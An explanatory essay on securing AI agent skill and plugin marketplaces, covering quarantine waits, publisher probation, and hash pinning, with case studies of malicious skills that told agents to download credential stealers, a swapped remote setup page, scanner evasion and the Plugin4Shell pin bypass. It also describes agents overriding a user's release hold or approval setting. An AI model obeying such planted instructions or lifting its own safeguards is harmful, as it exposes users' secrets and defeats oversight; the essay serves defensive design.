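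The disagreement depends on how malware gets discovered. If a scanner would find it on the second day, everyone can wait seven days and it will still be caught. But a universal wait protects nobody from malware that people would notice only after losing money, because it just postpones the discovery by a week. GitHub's figures and the review don't separate these cases. Scanners are probably good enough to make waiting worthwhile against programs that steal passwords in familiar ways, but they are much less likely to catch a skill that gives biased advice.

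The same essay proposes an upload queue instead, in which the registry holds every release before anyone can install it. During the hold, the registry could scan the release, open it to outside security companies, show what has changed and let volunteers try it. It could also notify all the maintainers, who might not know that someone had published in their name. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" collection. The essay recommends a queue for agent skills too.

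A queue is fairer than individual waiting because nobody tests a new release without agreeing to. But it also removes the ordinary users who might have reported problems, so only scanners, researchers and volunteers are left to find them, and they need access to the files. ClawHub blocks downloads of pending releases. This makes sense for a check lasting minutes, but over three days it would prevent the outside inspection that the wait is meant to allow.

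### Urgent fixes

Quarantine also delays good releases, some of which are urgent. When an update fixes a security flaw, attackers can exploit the flaw in every copy that hasn't been updated. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), which favors waiting, treats this risk as the one counter-argument and recommends watching security advisories closely.

The usual answer is to let security updates through at once, as Dependabot does. This exemption gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, because exempted releases get no extra scrutiny. An exemption should therefore require someone other than the publisher, such as the maintainers of an advisory database, to have confirmed that the flaw exists and that this version repairs it.

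Even then, the exemption should cover only the waiting period, not the security check. A fix for the calendar plugin could skip a three-day wait but still go through a five-minute scan. Similarly, under the upload-queue proposal, a person reviews urgent releases early while all the automated checks still run to the end. Registries could charge companies for early review and use the money to pay reviewers.

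### Waiting doesn't identify malware

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package doesn't become trustworthy by being 24 hours or 30 days old, and that a delay holds back a trusted maintainer's urgent fix for as long as an attacker's release. It accepts that a short wait can be a reasonable extra layer of protection. Sonatype sells an alternative that analyzes new releases for unusual behavior, quarantines the suspicious ones and blocks those it finds malicious.

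The argument is correct but incomplete. Patient attackers can also delay their malware until the usual waiting period has passed, as Datadog expects some to do. But Sonatype's product is itself a hold that ends with a check. If the check doesn't recognise a new attack on the first day, it lets the release through, which is the weakness a waiting period is meant to cover. Sonatype's article gives no recall or false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

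A marketplace can require a plugin to pass a check and wait three days before release. The wait allows time to discover unfamiliar attacks that the check misses, and the check can stop familiar attacks that would take longer than three days to discover. Most users would hardly notice the delay for plugins from established publishers, because they can usually use an earlier version in the meantime.

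### The marketplace, the employer or the user

A marketplace is best placed to hold a release because one decision protects every user, including those who have never heard of minimum release ages. It also has information that users lack, such as what else the account has published. After a severe finding, ClawHub can make a publisher's later releases start out hidden, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

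But a marketplace can quarantine only what passes through it. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, which lists over four million skill files, or on skills.rest, another marketplace. An agent can also copy a skill directly from a code repository. An employer can cover more of these routes by checking everything its staff add, regardless of source.

Anthropic offers such a check to companies on its Enterprise plan. When somebody uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, a Claude model reviews the contents, usually within one or two minutes. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, there are three possible results:

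- A pass lets the plugin install normally.
- A warning means that Claude couldn't fully verify the plugin. People can still use it after acknowledging a caution banner.
- A fail blocks the plugin, unless somebody with the right permission chooses "Allow anyway".

The scan has been on by default since October 2026 for companies that hadn't already chosen a setting. It doesn't cover plugins that were in the organisation before the scan was switched on, skills that staff create with Claude, MCP servers (which connect agents to outside tools and data), or skills that those servers share. Organisations get no scan if they manage their own encryption keys, keep no data with Anthropic or use its settings for American health-privacy law. These are likely to include some of the companies with the most sensitive data.

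A pass means only that the scan found no sign that the plugin was built to misuse its access. The scan doesn't cover carelessly built plugins, and Anthropic gives no error rates. The company describes the scan as a review of the plugin's contents and doesn't mention running the plugin.

An individual user can set a minimum release age without anyone else's cooperation, but it is easy to bypass by accident. The upload-queue essay describes a developer whose project has a waiting period but who installs one Python package outside the project. That one install command would have been enough to install the compromised version of LiteLLM, a popular library for working with language models.

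### Why the agent can't be allowed to lift the hold

The agent itself could also get around a user's setting. Minimum release age is typically one line in a configuration file, and an agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to change or override it. Even without bad intent, an agent may treat switching off the wait as an ordinary step in the task if, for example, a user asks for a calendar summary by nine o'clock and the only suitable plugin has two days left to wait.

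An attacker may be behind an agent's request to lift the hold. Agents read web pages, messages and the instructions of plugins they already have, and any of these could describe a held plugin as an urgent fix. The hold is meant to protect the user when the agent has misjudged a plugin, and it can't do that if the agent's judgement is enough to lift it.

A flaw in OpenClaw shows how easily this can happen by mistake. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) reports that in affected versions of the Skill Workshop feature, the agent could use its own tool call to apply a change even when the user had set changes to wait for approval. The advisory limits the problem to that feature and configuration.

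The hold therefore has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the marketplace's servers or a company system that its account can't administer. The agent can still ask for an exception. Under Anthropic's enterprise scan, a person who uploaded a blocked plugin can't unblock it without separate authority, and permission covers only that version. This is a sensible rule that would work for agents too. The agent could explain why it wants the calendar plugin early, and a person could then approve that one release, identified by its content hash, without shortening the wait for anything else.

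## Probation for new publishers

Probation applies to a publisher's account rather than to a single release, so it continues after a release leaves quarantine and covers whatever the publisher uploads next. While an account has little history, the marketplace limits how many plugins it can publish, how many people can install them, or how fast its updates spread. Its releases still go through the usual tests, and the limits reduce the harm from malicious plugins that pass them. A plugin that steals passwords does far less damage if it reaches 25 users than if it reaches 5,000.

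### Why honest newcomers come under suspicion

A publisher's record is of little use if a publisher with a bad one can start again under a new identity. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to analyze what happens when new identities are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets two points and the victim loses one, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see how each name has behaved. If players can't change their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round, and cooperating is the best policy. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer with no history, so trusting newcomers rewards cheating.

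The players can prevent people from cheating and then changing names by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes cheat the newcomer in return. Anyone who cheats and changes names then has to go through this again. In practice, newcomers usually face milder treatment. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's payment to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once.

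The model also gives the size of the dues. Let *α* be the share of players who leave after each round, and *q* the chance that an established player takes dues from a newcomer. Cheating earns an established player one extra point. In the next round, a cheat who has taken a new name expects (2 − *α*)*q* points fewer than a player who kept a good name, and has a chance of 1 − *α* of still being in the game. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the dues therefore deter cheating if:

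(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q* ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* has to be about 0.58. The average player, who stays for ten rounds, earns about 9.5 points instead of the 10 possible under full cooperation. The loss comes from the dues, which apply to honest newcomers as well as returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when people can easily change names, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than treating all newcomers worse at first. In a large group, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so even a more lenient rule that distrusts newcomers only in the round after such an incident would leave them under suspicion nearly all the time.

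Unlike this model, a plugin marketplace has an operator who can remove plugins and ban accounts. Its attackers are also harder to deter, because someone who wants to steal a batch of passwords and leave doesn't need a good reputation afterwards. Probation can deter such a person only by reducing what each account earns or raising what it costs.

A registration fee would raise the cost of opening a new account, but it would burden some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, so a fee high enough to stop wealthy cheats also keeps out poor but honest players. This problem is severe in plugin marketplaces. A $25 fee would hardly matter to anyone who can afford to rent the malware used in ClawHavoc, but it might well deter a student who wants to share a free plugin.

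### An attacker's profit from one account

An attacker who opens an account and publishes a malicious plugin can earn money from it until the marketplace removes it:

expected profit = (1 − *p*) × *g* × *n* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a check stops the plugin before anyone installs it, *g* is the average gain per install, *n* is the number of installs before removal, and *c* is the cost of the account and of preparing the plugin.

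The following figures are invented. The plugin gets 20 installs a day for ten days, so *n* is 200. Most victims have little worth stealing, and the average gain is $2. The check catches half of all such plugins. The account and the preparation cost $20, and keeping the account idle for 90 days instead of 14 costs another $3.

| Rule for new publishers | Expected takings | Cost | Expected profit |
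|---|---|---|---|
| Account at least 14 days old | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| Account at least 90 days old | $200 | $23 | $177 |
| 14 days old, at most 25 installs | $25 | $20 | $5 |
| 14 days old, at most 10 installs | $10 | $20 | −$10 |

The longer wait barely affects the profit because the attacker has nothing to do while the account ages. It delays the first attack, but an attacker who opens one account a day will have another ready every day after the first 90 days. A cap on installs directly reduces the attacker's revenue, and with these figures the attacker breaks even at 20 installs.

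A waiting period helps more if scanners can examine the plugin during it. If the plugin had to be open to inspection for 90 days before anyone could install it, and this raised *p* to 75%, the attacker's profit would fall to $77. That is still far more than the profit under a cap of 25 installs.

The attacker could respond to the cap by opening more accounts. Eight accounts could reach the original 200 victims, but the total profit would fall from $180 to about $40. The accounts would probably share code or a server, so finding one could expose the rest. A cap is much less effective against someone targeting a particular victim, because a single install at the right company could be worth thousands of dollars.

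Without a cap on installs, even an unknown plugin can spread quickly. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers at the security company exploited a flaw in ClawHub's rankings to make a test skill the most downloaded in its category. Within six days, the skill had run 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. A cap of 25 installs would have kept it off most of those machines, however popular it appeared. But the marketplace would have to exclude fake installs from the count, or a rival could use them to fill an honest newcomer's quota.

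### The account with 314 malicious skills

A cap on the number of plugins per publisher could limit accounts like the one that published more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that the company had analysed 314 skills from this account and judged them all malicious. They made up about a tenth of the ClawHub skills VirusTotal had examined. They covered subjects from finance to social media, but all used the ClawHavoc trick of a required download. No antivirus engine had flagged the files in one of them, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool that VirusTotal examined closely.

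If ClawHub had limited new accounts to three skills each until a person reviewed their work, the account that published 314 skills would have had to stop at three. Its owner would have needed 105 accounts to publish them all. The owners of the twelve accounts that published 1,184 malicious skills could have published only 36 without opening more accounts.

Limiting how fast an account can publish is a much weaker safeguard. A user-written skill on ClawHub that helps people stay within the platform's limit lists it as five releases an hour. At that rate, an account could publish 314 skills in under three days.

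An install cap has to cover all of an account's plugins together. The 314-skill account had almost 7,000 downloads in total, or about 22 per skill, so a cap of 25 on each skill might have had little effect. A cap of 25 on the whole account would have stopped nearly all of them.

The marketplace should apply a single cap across everything that one user controls. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, any signed-in user can create an additional publisher for an organisation, and ClawHub doesn't mark it as trusted. If each publisher had its own allowance, an attacker could get around the cap without opening a second account.

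Some attackers would stay under a cap on the number of plugins. The account that Unit 42 caught imitating ClawHavoc in May published only two skills. An install cap would still have limited the harm from those two.

ClawHub does eventually remove malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed 627 malicious skills, and a second check on 15 July found only 23 still on record, of which ClawHub had labeled 19 malicious and four suspicious. All the malicious skills from the two accounts that had published most of the 627 were gone. Probation would have limited the damage before the removals.

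### Rules at ClawHub, Google Play and Visual Studio Code

ClawHub's main requirement for new publishers is a minimum GitHub account age. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 sets the minimum at one week and says this "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". A user-written guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that demands 14 days, so the marketplace may have lengthened the wait. The June release notes from ClawHub (2026) show that it was still looking up account ages but don't give the minimum.

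Once an account is old enough, ClawHub applies stricter measures only when it finds signs of trouble. After a severe finding, it can hide a publisher's later releases, and it can also hide existing ones until someone reviews the problem. OpenClaw says that moderators can lift this hold if the finding was a false positive. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of marketplace abuse by publishers. An account that crosses the threshold for a possible ban can get an automatic warning with a deadline. If the account is still over the threshold at the first scan after that deadline, ClawHub may act automatically, though it doesn't do so for less certain signals.

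Probation applies to publishers who have no record yet, unlike bans, which respond to a bad one. A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open a replacement account for free. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenClaw automatically bans publishers when VirusTotal identifies known malware in their files. This is a sensible response to strong evidence, but by then the account has already had the same reach as any other.

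On Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, a developer with a personal account created after 13 November 2023 must run a closed test before releasing an app to the public. Only invited people can install the app during this test. Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* requires at least 12 testers who have stayed in the test for 14 consecutive days. The developer then applies for public release by answering questions about the test, and Google usually reviews the application within a week.

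The rule originally required 20 testers. Gluck (2023) announced it in *Ensuring high-quality apps on Google Play*, arguing that testing produces better apps and noting that apps using Google's testing tools had, on average, three times the installs and engagement of others. That difference may arise because careful developers are more likely both to test and to make good apps. In December 2024, Google reduced the number to 12 because developers with small audiences struggled to find 20 testers.

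Visual Studio Code relies more on telling users about a publisher's record. A publisher can earn a blue check mark by proving ownership of a web domain and staying in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months. The first time users install an extension from a third-party publisher, Visual Studio Code also asks them to confirm that they trust that publisher. Users who accept a bundle of extensions trust the publisher of every extension in it, some of whom they may never have heard of. Neither the check mark nor the prompt limits how many people an unknown publisher can reach.

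Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours after publication before automatically installing extension updates, except those from "trusted publishers" such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI (InfoQ, *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay*, 2026). Neither InfoQ's article nor the editor's documentation describes the exemption as covering every publisher with a blue check mark. InfoQ calls the exemption strange because publishers with huge audiences are the most valuable ones to hijack. The delay is supposed to catch updates from compromised accounts, whereas exempting trusted publishers would make sense if the danger were dishonest newcomers.

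Google says its questions about the closed test are partly meant to prevent malware, but it gives no figures for malware before and after the rule. The documentation for ClawHub and Visual Studio Code includes no measurements of their rules' effects either. Without such measurements, nobody can say how much probation reduces malware, and the argument for it rests on attackers' incentives and past attacks.

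### Attackers who wait, buy or steal

An attacker can open a batch of GitHub accounts today and use them next month. ClawHub measures age from when the GitHub account was created, so an account that has sat unused for five years passes the age check. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans skills for "account warming or farming", which means making accounts look established, and forbids publishers from rotating accounts to avoid limits. These rules give ClawHub grounds for a ban but don't help it recognise the accounts. Measuring age from an account's first release would be better, because the attacker would then have to publish something that others could inspect.

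Attackers can also pay to get through a closed test. Google lets developers recruit their own testers, and some services supply testers for a fee, presumably mostly to honest developers who don't know 12 willing people. Google asks whether the testers used the app as real users would and can demand more testing if they did too little, which makes fake testers more expensive. Even 12 genuine testers would probably miss a malicious app that behaved well for two weeks or copied their passwords without any visible effect.

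The attack on XZ Utils would have defeated almost any probation period. An account using the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions to this compression tool in 2021, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins to a test machine had become slightly slower.

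By then, Jia Tan had a long record, many accepted contributions and the trust of a colleague. A year's probation would have ended well before the attack. Requiring proof of identity might have helped, because nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, but volunteers often contribute under pseudonyms for good reasons. Most criminals can't carry out an attack that takes more than two years of real work, so probation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop those who can.

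Buying an established plugin is quicker than earning a good record as a new publisher. InfoQ describes an attacker who bought more than 30 plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites, and acquired the good record their former owner had built. The attacker added a backdoor in the first change to the code, then waited eight months before using it.

Attackers can also steal accounts that already have a good record. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that struck npm in September 2025, stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Each stolen account let it infect more packages and reach more developers through them. Probation for new publishers would have done nothing to stop it, because the accounts belonged to real people with long histories.

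Agent marketplaces could suffer the same kind of attack. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that ClawHub relies on GitHub for logins. According to Coinlive, the head of information security at the security company SlowMist warned that someone with GitHub credentials stolen by the worm could log in to ClawHub as the real developer and publish malicious skills. *Context Matters* also found skills listed under GitHub account names that their owners had given up. In some cases, a stranger could have taken over the address, so the researchers reserved the names to prevent this. If a marketplace ties a publisher's record to an account name, the next holder of that name can inherit the record.

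### When probation should end

Google's closed test ends after a fixed time, while Visual Studio Code's check mark requires both time and proof of domain ownership. Time alone is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet. Clean releases are better evidence, but the first few don't prove much. By the formula used earlier for clean runs, three clean releases in a row would be unsurprising even if a publisher did harm in more than half of its releases. An attacker can also publish harmless plugins until the limits end.

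Real use is harder to fake if the marketplace measures it well. The attackers behind ClawHavoc inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above honest ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The ranking flaw that Silverfort exploited allowed this on a larger scale. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* says that OpenClaw fixed it within a day of the report in March 2026. ClawHub now counts at most one download a day per user, or per network address for people who aren't logged in. Fake downloads still cost very little, so continued use by established accounts over several weeks would be much stronger evidence.

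Requiring publishers to prove their identity makes it harder for a banned publisher to return, but the identity can stay hidden from the public. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single identifier for each marketplace, unconnected to the person's real name. In their illustration, a publisher writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. A trusted organisation checks the signature, confirms that this person has not requested a pseudonym before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the organisation's signature onto the sheet, so the publisher can take it out and show that the pseudonym is genuine. The organisation never sees the pseudonym, and encryption can do the same online.

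Under this system, a banned publisher can't get a second identifier, and honest publishers can remain anonymous. But somebody has to verify everyone's identity at the start, and criminals could pay other people to apply on their behalf. Mistaken bans would also be more serious, since an honest publisher couldn't start again either, so the marketplace would need a good appeals process.

It is probably best to require several conditions together and raise the install limit in steps. A publisher might start with a cap of 25 installs, move to 250 after a month of real use without a serious finding, and then to 2,500 after a human review. An attacker could still meet every condition, but would have to maintain a useful plugin for months and would risk losing that work in one attack. Proof of identity could speed up the process, but publishers would still need a record of use.

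### When probation should start again

A marketplace should impose new limits when the person in control of a plugin may have changed, most clearly after a transfer. Moving a ClawHub package to another publisher normally requires administrator access on both sides, according to OpenClaw. This prevents theft but not a willing sale like that of the WordPress plugins. Similar caution is warranted when a plugin adds a maintainer who can publish releases, as the XZ Utils case showed, and when someone recovers a lost account or an account publishes a release after years of being inactive.

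An unusual publishing method may be a sign that an account has been stolen. ClawHub lets publishers link a package to one GitHub repository and one automated release procedure, so that they don't need to store a long-lasting password there. If such a publisher uploads a release by another route, the marketplace could hold it and ask for confirmation. Some of these holds would be false alarms, because ClawHub still requires the older route for certain kinds of release. A thief who controls the linked repository might also avoid the check by using the normal route.

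A marketplace can limit how quickly a popular plugin's next update spreads, even though it can't return the plugin to a cap of 25 installs once thousands of people have it. One reader quoted by InfoQ suggests sending an update to 5% of users immediately, another 10% a couple of hours later, and the rest over several days. If somebody notices on the first day that the update is malicious, most users never receive it. This would also help when a publisher collects installs honestly and then turns harmful, as the owners of some cloned skills on the skills.sh marketplace did.

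Probation should restart after a change of control or a request for much broader access, but not after every update. Restarting it with every update would give publishers a reason to put off security fixes, and users would soon get used to warnings about plugins they had relied on for years. A confirmed malicious release should lead to a ban rather than more probation, unless the evidence suggests that somebody stole the account. In that case, the owner should get the account back with temporary limits, because the thief may still be able to get in.

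### The cost to honest newcomers

Age limits on GitHub accounts place little burden on honest publishers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected profiles of roughly 5,300 people who published agent skills. The median account was eight and a half years old, and the newest was seven days old. A 14-day limit would have delayed very few, while a one-year limit would have excluded 584, or 11%. The paper suggests that some newer accounts may exist only to distribute skills, but it doesn't report that newer accounts published more malicious ones.

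Judging publishers by their popularity would be much less fair. More than half of these accounts had fewer than ten followers on GitHub, and 18% had none. Requiring ten followers would exclude most honest authors, and an attacker could easily create or buy that many.

Caps on installs affect only newcomers whose plugins become popular, but they can do those newcomers considerable harm. If the calendar plugin's publisher is honest and 400 people want it in the first week, a cap of 25 turns away 375 of them. Some will choose a worse plugin or copy the files from somewhere with no checks. Friedman and Resnick found that dues do less harm overall when established players receive them than when they are lost, and a wait or a cap transfers nothing to anyone. The marketplace can at least use the period to learn something, for example by asking the first 25 users whether the plugin did what they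 expected.

Caps on the number of plugins mostly affect publishers with large collections. OpenClaw accepts such collections if the plugins are distinct, maintained and used. A company moving 80 existing tools to ClawHub would immediately reach a three-plugin limit, even if it had no malicious intent.

Publishers like these need a way to request an early review, in which a person examines the collection and raises the limit. A marketplace could also let them pay a refundable deposit. Friedman and Resnick mention a bond that players lose if a central authority finds that they misbehaved, but prefer fees because internet users often distrust central authorities. This objection is weaker for a marketplace, which already decides which plugins to remove. But a deposit large enough to deter a professional criminal would be too much for many hobbyists, so it should be an optional alternative to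 waiting.

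## Plugins that change after approval

An approval covers a plugin's files as they were when tested. Users may later get something different because the publisher releases a new version, the plugin loads outside content that has changed, or somebody else takes over the account or project. Any of these changes can make a plugin dangerous even if it behaved safely throughout its test, and a content hash reveals only some of them.

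| What changes | Example with the calendar plugin | Does the plugin's hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The publisher adds a weather forecast to the morning summary | Yes |
| Outside content | Somebody edits a web page that the plugin has the agent read | No |
| Owner | The publisher sells the project | Not until the new owner releases a version |

### New versions

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 7,959 skill files on GitHub. At least 40% had more than one version, and 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure.

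Even a short change to a plugin can alter what an agent does. The team gave 16 open models requests to which a newly added rule applied. Adding the rule to the skill raised the share of answers that followed it by 41 percentage points on average. Agents working in a sandbox also responded to new rules, though the effect was about half as large when they could choose whether to open the skill. These revisions were benign, but a malicious line would reach the agent the same way, so a marketplace needs to test even small edits.

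A reassuring description of the edit isn't a good reason either. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that changes made for security reasons rarely produced an observable reduction in risk.

Some marketplaces never receive the new version. *Context Matters* explains that ClawHub keeps its own copy of each skill, but skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, lists skills that stay in outside repositories. If a repository's owner edits a skill, the same listing leads to the edited files.

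Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 attack in which somebody copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills. The copied skills were identical to the originals when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets. The skills kept their listings and existing installs.

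By 2 August, the marketplace showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Individual skills repeatedly showed nearly 300,000 installs each, which suggests that many users installed the whole set and were counted several times. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. A three-day waiting period that began with the listing would have ended before the skills turned harmful. Even a seven-day wait that restarted on 11 July would have ended about two weeks too early. A new sandbox test would have been more likely to catch the credential theft, since Zenity's sandbox runs recorded it.

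### Content on someone else's server

A plugin can also change without any edit to its files. If its script needs a software library but doesn't specify the version, the computer installs whichever version is newest at that moment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a common Python tool did this without notifying the user.

A skill can also have the agent read instructions from a web page each time it runs. *Technical Report* found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched untrusted outside content and that 2.9% fetched content and ran it.

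In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a skill of this kind. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR built a skill for designing web pages with Google's tool Stitch, got it into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, and advertised it on Instagram. The skill sent agents to a documentation site for setup directions, at an address AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

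Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of them all. Nobody else has confirmed these claims, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace.

The weakness is well established. The Hacker News notes that the scanners examine only the submitted package and that others have independently demonstrated the problem with outside links. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the traces the experiment left on GitHub and found the skill file still available in September. The file contained no malicious code, and the only thing wrong with it was the address, which wasn't the one Google uses for Stitch.

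AIR's skill would probably have passed a sandbox test before publication too, because the page was harmless at the time. A reviewer could have caught it by checking who owned the address. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR later counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installs, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. This is also the firm's own figure, but it suggests that checking every address would be a lot of work.

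### New owners

When a project changes hands, its files stay the same at first, so neither a hash check nor a new test would detect the transfer. But the new owner can now release the next version to people who trusted the old one. Someone who hijacks a publisher's account can do the same.

Skills in outside repositories are especially exposed. *Context Matters* found seven abandoned repositories open to takeover, which supplied 121 listed skills, one with more than 1,000 recorded installs. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports 925 hijacked skills in use by 134,000 agents, though these are AIR's own figures.

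A marketplace that hosts plugins can see when one moves to another account and can return the next release to quarantine. A marketplace that only lists outside repositories has to check for transfers itself. It could record the hosting service's permanent identifier for each repository, since a stranger who registers an abandoned name gets a new identifier. But if the owner sells the account password, the marketplace may see no change.

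The web addresses in a plugin's instructions can also change owners. If the publisher stops paying for a documentation site's address, anyone can buy it and put up a different page.

### Checking that the approved files are the installed files

A content hash can tie an approval to exact files. The procedure is simple:

1. The marketplace tests a release and records the hash of every file in it.
2. The user's software downloads the release and computes the hashes again from the files it received.
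3. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or extra, the software refuses to install the plugin.
4. The software repeats the comparison before each use, in case something has changed the files since.

The hashes have to cover the plugin's whole folder. In the skills.sh campaign, the harmful command was in a secondary document, so a hash of the main instruction file alone could have missed it. The plugin should also list the exact version and hash of each library it needs. Legitimate plugins that save notes in their own folders would fail the comparison, so they would need to store data elsewhere.

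Many installations don't check that a plugin is still the version that was approved. Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came with no fixed version and no content hash. A user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in the main branch of its repository at the time. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning a plugin, which means recording the hash that identifies one saved state of the repository and having agents install only that state.

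In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pinned plugins. The agents requested the pinned code but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to work. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents.

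Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the switched code could reach existing users without their doing anything.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages. Codex's changelog mentions the new check, but the release notes for the Claude Code version that AIR lists as fixed don't. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and doesn't plan to fix it. AIR reported no fix for Copilot, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes to a repository. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its hosting service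 blocks the trick, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve this, because the agent's software does the final check on the user's computer. That seems right, since a correct hash published by a marketplace protects only users whose software compares it with the installed files.

According to Moltis' *Third-Party Skills Security*, the agent software records which version of a repository the user installed. If the local copy later differs, Moltis disables all skills from that repository until the user explicitly trusts them again. This prevents silent changes, but it gives little protection to a user who approves the new version without looking at it.

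### Testing every version again

If a plugin's hash changes, the old approval no longer applies and the new version needs its own test. The extra work would be manageable. Wang and colleagues counted 6,957 revisions among the 7,959 files they sampled, so testing every revision would have almost doubled the number of tests.

Most skills rarely change. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software-engineering skills on ClawHub and found 969 with only one version. The most frequently revised skill had 72 versions, and SkillDetonate, the sandbox system described earlier, could test them all in about three hours. Some long release histories were mostly repeat releases with no substantive changes.

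Reviewing repeated false alarms about the same honest tools would take more effort than running the sandbox tests. The marketplace could save reviewers' time by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and showing only the differences. The old version should be the last one that a person reviewed, even if there have been several releases since. Otherwise, a publisher could introduce something harmful through a series of small changes, none of which looks important.

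Retesting also gives an attacker more chances. If a test catches 85% of malicious versions and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches ten altered versions in a row is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the attacker has about an 80% chance of getting at least one through. The security firm Trail of Bits got past several skill scanners and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes. One clearly malicious version should therefore be enough to suspend the publisher's account and prevent further attempts.

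### An update that asks for network access

Suppose version 1.0 of the calendar plugin reads a calendar file on the user's computer and does not use the network. Version 1.1 adds a weather forecast from an online service. The purpose is reasonable, but the plugin can now send the user's private calendar data over the network.

The new hash means the approval of version 1.0 doesn't carry over. The marketplace also has to detect the new access itself, because publishers often get their tool lists wrong. It should compare the two versions' files and sandbox records. In a skill, the request for network access may be only a sentence telling the agent to look up the weather.

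Because the access has changed, the marketplace returns version 1.1 to quarantine for three days, and users keep version 1.0 during that time. A tester runs both versions with a bait credential and an invented calendar that includes a dentist's appointment in Leeds. Version 1.0 contacts no outside servers. The decision about version 1.1 depends on what it sends and where.

| What version 1.1 sends | Recipient | Decision |
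|---|---|---|
| "Leeds" and the date | The weather service named in the description | Approve after the wait |
| The whole calendar | The weather service named in the description | Hold, and ask the publisher to send only the place and date |
| The bait credential | A server that the description doesn't mention | Block the release and suspend the account |

If the marketplace approves the update, a person should still have to accept the new access before the agent installs it. The user's software can then limit the plugin to the weather service's address. If version 1.1 also fixes a security flaw, the publisher can release the fix separately as version 1.0.1. That version needs no new access, so it can skip the wait once someone other than the publisher has confirmed the flaw and the fix.

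The approval leaves one new risk. Version 1.0 took in nothing from outside, but the agent now reads whatever the weather service returns. A later reply could include instructions for the agent, and the hash of version 1.1 would still match.

### Limits on outside instructions

A hash can detect changes to content on someone else's server, but it can't prevent them. The user's software would have to record a page's hash on the day of the test and refuse to load the page if the hash no longer matched. This would work for a setup guide that seldom changes, but not for a weather forecast, which must change to be useful.

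The marketplace could require publishers to include a copy of setup guides and other instructions in the plugin's folder. Testers would then examine the same text that agents follow, and the plugin's hash would cover it. Publishers would have to release a new version whenever a guide changed, which is inconvenient but lets the marketplace test the change. Under this rule, AIR could not have replaced its setup page without submitting a new release.

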